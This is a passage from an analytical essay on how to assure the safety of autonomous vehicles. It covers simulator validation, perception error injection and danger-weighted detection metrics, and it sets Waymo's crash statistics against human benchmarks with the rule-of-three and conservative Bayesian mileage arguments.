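Suppose a risky manoeuvre earns 10 points in four simulators and 0 in a fifth, where a pedestrian gets hurt. The average is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so with *λ* = 1 the manoeuvre scores 8 − 4 = 4. A cautious manoeuvre that earns 7 points in every simulator scores 7, so it is chosen. This works only if the simulators make different mistakes. If none of their training recordings contains a child running out from behind a van, all five may wrongly predict that nobody will. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly thought that earlier methods of estimating a model's uncertainty helped but did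 not fully solve the problem.

For harder tasks, they also suggested repeating the process by running the trained program in the real environment, recording what happens, retraining the simulator and training the program again. For cars, each round requires running an imperfect program on real roads under human supervision, and the Tempe crash showed the limits of that supervision.

### Checking a simulator against real conflicts

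To validate a simulator, a company needs real conflicts that the simulator was not trained on. It starts the simulation a few seconds before each conflict, using the same software that was driving at the time, and compares the result with what happened on the road. If the real car braked 1.1 seconds after a cyclist swerved and stopped 2 metres short of him, the simulated car should do about the same.

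The number of real conflicts limits what the company can claim, however many simulations it runs. Let *d* be the share of conflicts in which the software passes in the simulator but would fail on the road. Then

$$\text{real failure rate} \le \text{simulated failure rate} + d$$

If the company checks 300 real conflicts and finds no such mismatch, *d* could still be as high as 1%, by the same arithmetic as for the school buses. Ten million simulated runs without a failure would then support only the claim that the software fails in less than about 1% of real conflicts. To claim a lower failure rate, the company needs to check more real conflicts or have a good argument that the simulator's errors are harmless.

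*WorldLens* (2025) tests learned simulators by having a driving policy steer through generated video until it reaches its destination, hits something or leaves the road. Completing the route is some evidence that the video stayed coherent. But a policy would also complete more routes in a simulator whose pedestrians always got out of the way, so a company using the simulator still has to compare the outcomes with real drives.

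Engineers need to check simulated pedestrians separately. They can collect real encounters at crossings, place simulated people in the same positions, and compare how many cross in front of a car three seconds away, how many turn back, and how fast they move. They also have to vary the car's approach, because people respond to a car that slows down. The simulation has to match the range of behaviour as well as the averages. In the IEEE figures for people who cross illegally, the average speed was 1.8 metres per second and the highest was 4.6, so a simulator in which everyone moves at 1.8 would match the average but leave out people who run.

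In the example images in Nvidia's paper, pedestrians look and move more naturally than in the company's older simulator. The paper's detection scores are for vehicles and lane lines, so they provide no evidence about how people react to a car.

### Putting errors into the vehicle's model

Engineers can test a vehicle's response to perception errors without generating any sensor data. They take the correct list of road users from a simple simulator, alter it as a faulty perception system might, and pass the altered list to the planner. A perception error model describes how to alter the list. In the formula by Yan and colleagues, the perceived world is the actual world plus an error.

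Many such models change or delete existing objects but cannot invent new ones. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) studied six kinds of error, which they call hallucinations, including invented objects. In their simulation, an automated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without signals while five other vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. They ran it 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them.

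Injected errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall and reduced the average minimum distance to other vehicles from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. The effect depended on the kind of error:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, as a multiple of the odds without injected errors |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blank | 4.92 |
| Directions are wrong by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
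| A vehicle that does not exist appears | 2.23 |
| Information arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong by up to 100% | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missing a real vehicle was the most dangerous error, but detecting one that wasn't there also more than doubled the odds of a crash. A developer who lowers the detection threshold to miss fewer people can therefore cause other crashes.

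The multiples probably understate the danger of an error that actually occurs. In half of the test conditions, the program randomly either injected an error for the whole run or injected none, and this was set at the start of each run. The probability of injection was 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%, or 18% on average. About two-fifths of the runs in the second group therefore probably contained no injected error.

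The study used one junction, no pedestrians and a deliberately simple planner, so its figures don't transfer to a robotaxi. A company could still use the method by measuring how often its own perception system makes each kind of error and combining those rates with the chance that each kind leads to a collision.

It would also have to reproduce the timing of the errors. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten images in a row is one in ten billion. If the detector instead misses one pedestrian in ten throughout the encounter, perhaps because of their clothing, that chance is 10%, even though the average error rate is the same. Nascimento and colleagues cite models that learn such patterns from the recordings of production vehicles.

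### Scoring a missed person by the danger

The usual scores for detectors treat all objects alike, so missing a parked car 70 metres away counts as much as missing a cyclist in front of the bumper. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, weight each miss by its possible consequences. They use the distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to decide whether a missed object could be involved in a collision, then estimate the impact speed and the likely injury. The worst case in each image multiplies the score by a factor:

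| Likely result of hitting the missed object | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injury | 0.5 |
| Probable death | 0 |

In one street scene with nine objects, a detector found five and reported no false ones. Its precision (the share of reported objects that are real) was 100%, and its recall (the share of real objects it found) was 55.6%. It missed a cyclist in the car's path, so the safety score was zero. The team had increased the speeds in the recording to create the danger.

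The weighting can also change which detector scores higher. On recorded street scenes, Faster R-CNN beat YOLOv3 on the standard accuracy score, 0.64 to 0.51, but was slightly behind on the safety score, 0.46 to 0.48. Both detectors date from 2018 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Still, it shows that a developer who optimises the standard score may choose the one that scores lower on safety.

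The team chose the factors using its own judgement, and its scale rates scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as "good", which seems generous for a score that includes injuries. For a safety case, the number of dangerous misses per thousand encounters would be easier to defend than a single blended score. The metric also needs a correct list of everyone present, and it covers detection and tracking but not prediction or planning.

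### Can anyone assure a system without a list of road users?

Error injection and danger-weighted scores both need a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end network may not have. Nascimento and colleagues say their method also suits end-to-end policies, because the same distortions can affect the inputs from which the policy chooses an action. But without an object list, engineers simulating a missed pedestrian would have to erase the pedestrian from the camera images or alter the network's internal values, and then show that the change resembles a real failure.

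Faults are also harder to repair without the list. In Tempe, investigators could tell that the software had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and Uber could fix that. If an end-to-end network drives at someone, engineers may have only the images and the resulting path. They can retrain the network on similar scenes but cannot be sure they have removed the cause.

Waymo's end-to-end network still outputs a list of objects, and a separate layer checks the planned path. The list helps investigators only if the path depends on it. Engineers can test this by removing a person from a recorded scene. If the person disappears from the list but the car still steers around where they were, the path and the list are based on different information, so a correct list is not evidence that the path is safe.

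Nvidia's Alpamayo policies produce a written explanation alongside the planned path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes these explanations as interpretable. They may help an investigator, but a network can produce the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" even if the pedestrian was not the reason it slowed.

Nvidia turned part of OmniDreams into an end-to-end policy and compared it with the larger Alpamayo 1.5 in 574 reconstructed scenes. The new policy had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the improvement came from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0%. Frontal collisions fell from 1.0% to 0.9%, a difference of less than one scene. Replayed traffic can produce false rear collisions because a recorded vehicle following behind cannot brake. If the traffic in these scenes came from recordings, part of the gain may only mean that the new policy stays closer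 to the recorded speed.

Supporters of end-to-end driving can fairly point out that keeping a list of objects doesn't guarantee safety. Uber's software listed a class and a predicted path for every object, and a car running it still killed someone. An end-to-end network could also drive better by using cues that such a list doesn't record, such as where a pedestrian is looking.

The objection therefore applies more to the evidence for these systems than to their driving. Without a list, a company has to rely almost entirely on how the vehicle behaves in tests, and the number of real conflicts available to validate simulated tests limits what those tests can prove. A separate checking layer with its own sensors and its own list would make the safety case easier to make, but the company would then have to show how often that layer catches a dangerous path.

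*NVIDIA OmniDreams* proposes training one network both to generate the simulated world and to drive in it. This could save a great deal of training. Nvidia's policy ranked first in the older simulator as well as in OmniDreams, so its success was not limited to images from its own simulator. But the policy and the simulator could have the same blind spots. If the shared network has never learned what a person lying under a car looks like, the policy will not recognise one, and the simulator is unlikely to generate one for a test.

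## What crash statistics can and cannot show

Crash statistics avoid the main weakness of simulated tests because they count what happened to people on real roads. They also don't depend on knowing what is in the vehicle's model. If a robotaxi injures far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, then its gaps in recognition do less harm than the lapses of people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Doctors similarly prescribe drugs that worked in trials, even if nobody fully understands how they work.

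A count of injuries includes those caused by failures that nobody thought to list. It works as well for an end-to-end network as for a system with a readable list of road users, and it accounts for cases where one part of the system makes up for an error in another. But serious crashes are rare, so the count has to combine many miles, places and software versions.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

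By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact page. The page compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
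|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The intervals are rough calculations from those counts and assume the human crash rate is known exactly, so they reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark.

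Waymo builds that benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so the figures do not cover the freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars kept entering. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally, people have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's crashes divided by its own miles is a rate per vehicle, so comparing it with the 1.9 would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

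Waymo then raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human benchmark toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

### An independent check, and a harsher benchmark

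*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The researchers read descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo had 64 driverless crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60 to 75%).

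The method is independent of Waymo, but the mileage and crash reports come from the company. The study is a preprint, and its judgements about what people would report are subjective. It includes only one crash with a pedestrian, so its estimate of Waymo's rate for such crashes ranges from 3% to 169% of the human rate. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, which lowers the number of injuries but doesn't affect the pedestrian figures.

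The two human benchmarks differ greatly for pedestrian crashes. Waymo's benchmark is 0.34 per million miles, or 93 expected crashes over the distance its cars drove, while the IIHS rate from Teoh and colleagues is 0.084. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had 23 pedestrian crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's seven would be a reduction of about 69%, with an interval of 37 to 88%. This comparison is probably unfair to Waymo, whose cars do much of their driving in busy city centres. Waymo had fewer pedestrian crashes than expected under either benchmark, but the 93% reduction calculated from its own benchmark depends heavily on that choice.

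Critics also object that new, sensor-equipped cars should crash less than an average fleet of older ones. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the view that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly answers this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars. The benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers, whom a reference driver model leaves out. Streetsblog USA (2026) accordingly considers the average driver far too low a standard.

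These rates apply only to Waymo. No other company publishes its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This comparison cannot show how often a company's cars crash, because one company could have twice the crash rate of another with the same mix.

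### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. To see why, suppose a fleet has a true rate of *λ* deaths per mile and drives *n* miles. If deaths occur independently, the chance of none at all is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

A rate so high that a clean record would have had only a 5% chance is hard to believe after a clean record. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

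$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 300 encounters with school buses came from the same arithmetic.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse, it must drive

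$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but the result assumes a clean record. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles. The man who died in Dallas in August 2026, after another car had pushed him into a Waymo, would probably count, because Waymo's method includes crashes regardless of fault.

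The IIHS study found no deaths in 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could still have been as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million.

Pedestrian deaths need far more driving. About 7,500 pedestrians a year died on American roads in the early 2020s, while people drove about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is 2.3 deaths per billion miles, so

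$$n = \frac{3 \times 3.2 \times 10^{12}}{7{,}500} \approx 1.3 \text{ billion miles}$$

Waymo (2026) had counted a little over 220 million miles by the end of March, so it added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would reach 1.3 billion in about five years. The required mileage may be lower, because the national rate includes motorways, where there are few people on foot, and city streets are more dangerous for pedestrians. A single death would raise the requirement to about 2 billion miles. Until Waymo reaches the required mileage, the case that robotaxis kill fewer pedestrians rests on the fall in injuries. That is good evidence, but inferring fewer deaths from it means assuming that the crashes robotaxis still have are not unusually deadly.

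### What the average leaves out

A rare failure barely changes the average, even if it is very dangerous. Suppose that a fleet's rate of injuring pedestrians is 7% of the human rate in ordinary driving. In one mile out of every 10,000 it meets a situation it does not understand, where it is 100 times as dangerous as a human driver's average. Its overall rate is then about

$$0.07 + \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.08$$

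of the human rate. The reduction falls from 93% to 92%, which nobody would notice in the statistics.

None of the school-bus violations led to a collision, so they do not appear in crash statistics. In Austin, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 84% below the benchmark even though the school district kept documenting violations.

Overall crash statistics can also hide the risk to small groups of people. Waymo's tables do not separate children from other pedestrians. Suppose children would account for 5% of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers, or between four and five crashes. Waymo's cars have injured at least one child, in Santa Monica. If she was the only one, the data would be consistent with a child injury rate anywhere from under 1% to about 120% of the human rate. The 93% reduction for pedestrians overall therefore cannot establish that the cars are safer for children.

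Newly added cities pose a similar problem. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none 15% of the time. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

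Waymo's comparison covers five areas and leaves out some cities where it operates. One is San Antonio, where a robotaxi drove into a flooded road, an unfamiliar hazard. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports the incident and Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles.

### Do miles on old software count for the new?

The published rates combine every software release. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also pool different versions when they study features such as emergency braking. More than half of the miles have been driven since September 2025, when CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) put the total at 127 million. But the August 2025 release that sent cars past school buses shows that an update can worsen one behaviour while the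 average stays good.

The strictest rule would be to restart the count of miles and crashes with every release. Suppose each release drives 40 million miles before the next replaces it, which takes about ten weeks at 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about eight serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a release with none would have shown a real improvement. But even with no deaths, the upper bound on a release's death rate would be 7.5 per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate, so a company could not use this method to check each release for deaths as it could for serious injuries.

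Conservative Bayesian inference is a middle course between discarding all earlier miles and counting every one. Bayesian reasoning starts with a degree of belief and updates it with evidence, but an assessor can seldom justify a starting probability for every possible crash rate. The conservative method requires only one such judgement and otherwise makes the assumptions least favourable to the safety claim. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to simplify Bayesian reasoning without overestimating safety.

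Let *p* be the highest acceptable death rate and *ε* a much lower rate that the engineers were aiming for. From the design and the tests, the assessor has confidence *θ* that the true rate is no higher than *ε*. The worst case that fits this belief has two parts. With probability *θ* the rate is exactly *ε*, the highest value allowed, which makes a clean record less likely than any lower value would. Otherwise the rate is just above *p*, because a system that only narrowly fails is the hardest to expose by driving. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

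$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

With *p* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* at a tenth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence beforehand (*θ*) | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Good prior evidence can replace many miles of driving. But an assessor who starts with even odds needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated, because the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not justified.

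Miles on the old release affect the new one through *θ*, the starting confidence. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the old release met the lower rate *ε*, and 90% confident that the update did not make the car more dangerous. In the worst case, the 5% and 10% doubts do not overlap, so they add up to 15%. That leaves 85% starting confidence in the new release, which then needs 123 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 60% confident in the update, the starting confidence falls to 55% and the requirement rises to 280 million. The old miles count only to the extent that someone can argue the update did not make the car more dangerous. For the August 2025 release, that argument would have had to cover how a new prediction method interacted with an old rule about getting out of the way.

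The present fleet would take about seven months to drive even 123 million miles, and Waymo would probably update the software again in that time. In practice, companies start with small deployments and expand if nothing goes wrong. Popov and colleagues cite an argument by Bishop and others that this "confidence bootstrapping" is unavoidable, since any claim of extremely high reliability has some chance of being wrong. The same researchers use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage. The method still assumes that the roads in the next stage resemble those in the last.

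### Linking perception failures to crashes

Crash counts alone cannot predict how a fleet would do on a different mix of roads. Popov and colleagues built a model that could, in principle, make this prediction. It is a Markov model, in which the car moves at random between eight states and the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Each state specifies whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether there is a hazard it must brake for. The team took most of the rates of movement between states from recordings of human drivers.

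In a hazard state, the perception system may briefly miss the hazard, or the driving policy may fail to respond properly. Either error can cause an accident, which the model counts as serious above 15 metres per second and minor below that speed. The team calculated the chance of an accident over 9,100 hours, just over a year of nonstop driving.

When the policy handled every promptly detected hazard perfectly, the chance of a serious accident was about 0.1% if perception missed one hazard in 1,000 and about 0.01% if it missed one in 10,000. Perception failures added more risk between junctions than at junctions at high speed, but more risk at junctions at low speed. When perception was perfect but the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance of a serious accident was 1.2%. In runs where both could fail, the result depended mostly on the policy's failure rate.

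The results do not show that perception matters less, because the team compared a probability per hazard with a rate over time and chose both values itself. In the perception runs, it also assumed that the system always detected an overlooked hazard after a short delay and that no accident could happen before then. In Tempe, the software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

The model also covers only collisions between cars, and only one kind of hazard. Its limit of 15 metres per second is based on injuries to people inside cars. A pedestrian hit at 12 metres per second, the speed of the vehicle approaching the crossing in the first example, could easily die, but the collision would count as a minor accident in the model. The team's advice to improve perception on fast, open roads first therefore does not apply to pedestrians. A company could add pedestrians and use its own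 failure rates, but Popov and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to estimate many of the parameters reliably.

### Does a good average excuse a known failure?

Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three fewer per million miles. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so grounding it would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week if people drove those miles instead. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a RAND study which found that deploying automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. On this view, it would be perverse to let a failure that has hurt nobody stop a service that prevents injuries.

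Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, start from the duty a driver owes to each person on the road. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), they argue that the law should hold a computer driver to the standard of a reasonable human driver in the same situation, and hold the manufacturer responsible if the computer driver falls short. A motorist who passes a stopped school bus cannot escape the fine by pointing to 30 years without a crash. According to Infobae, Koopman also says dashboards of combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

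Supporters of the outcome view can reply that human drivers break this duty every day and nobody proposes to take them all off the road. A company that had to stop after every lapse might never operate, and human drivers would then hurt the people it would have protected. Holding the company liable after a crash compensates the victim without giving up that protection.

Others respond that the people who benefit from robotaxis may not be the people who bear the risk. If robotaxis prevent crashes between cars at junctions but endanger children near school buses, total crashes can fall while the children are worse off, and there is too little data to detect this. A company also knows about its repeated failures and can correct them in every car.

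The duty-of-care side has the better argument about known failures, because the fleet's benefit rarely depends on leaving them unfixed. The average crash rate is relevant to whether robotaxis should operate at all, but the narrower question about a defect is what it would take to avoid it. American recalls already work this way, since a manufacturer has to remedy an unreasonable risk even if its vehicles are safer than others. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and leaves that to its safety case.

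Some remedies do cost safety elsewhere, and then the statistics help. Suppose that the pause during school-bus hours that Austin's school district wanted would have removed 50,000 miles of driving a week. In Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark and Waymo has 0.52, so if people had driven those miles instead, the pause would have led to

$$0.05 \times (3.25 - 0.52) \approx 0.14$$

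extra injury crashes a week, or one about every seven weeks. To justify refusing, Waymo would have had to compare that with the number of school buses its cars were likely to pass illegally in the same seven weeks, and with the chance that a child would be crossing in front of one.
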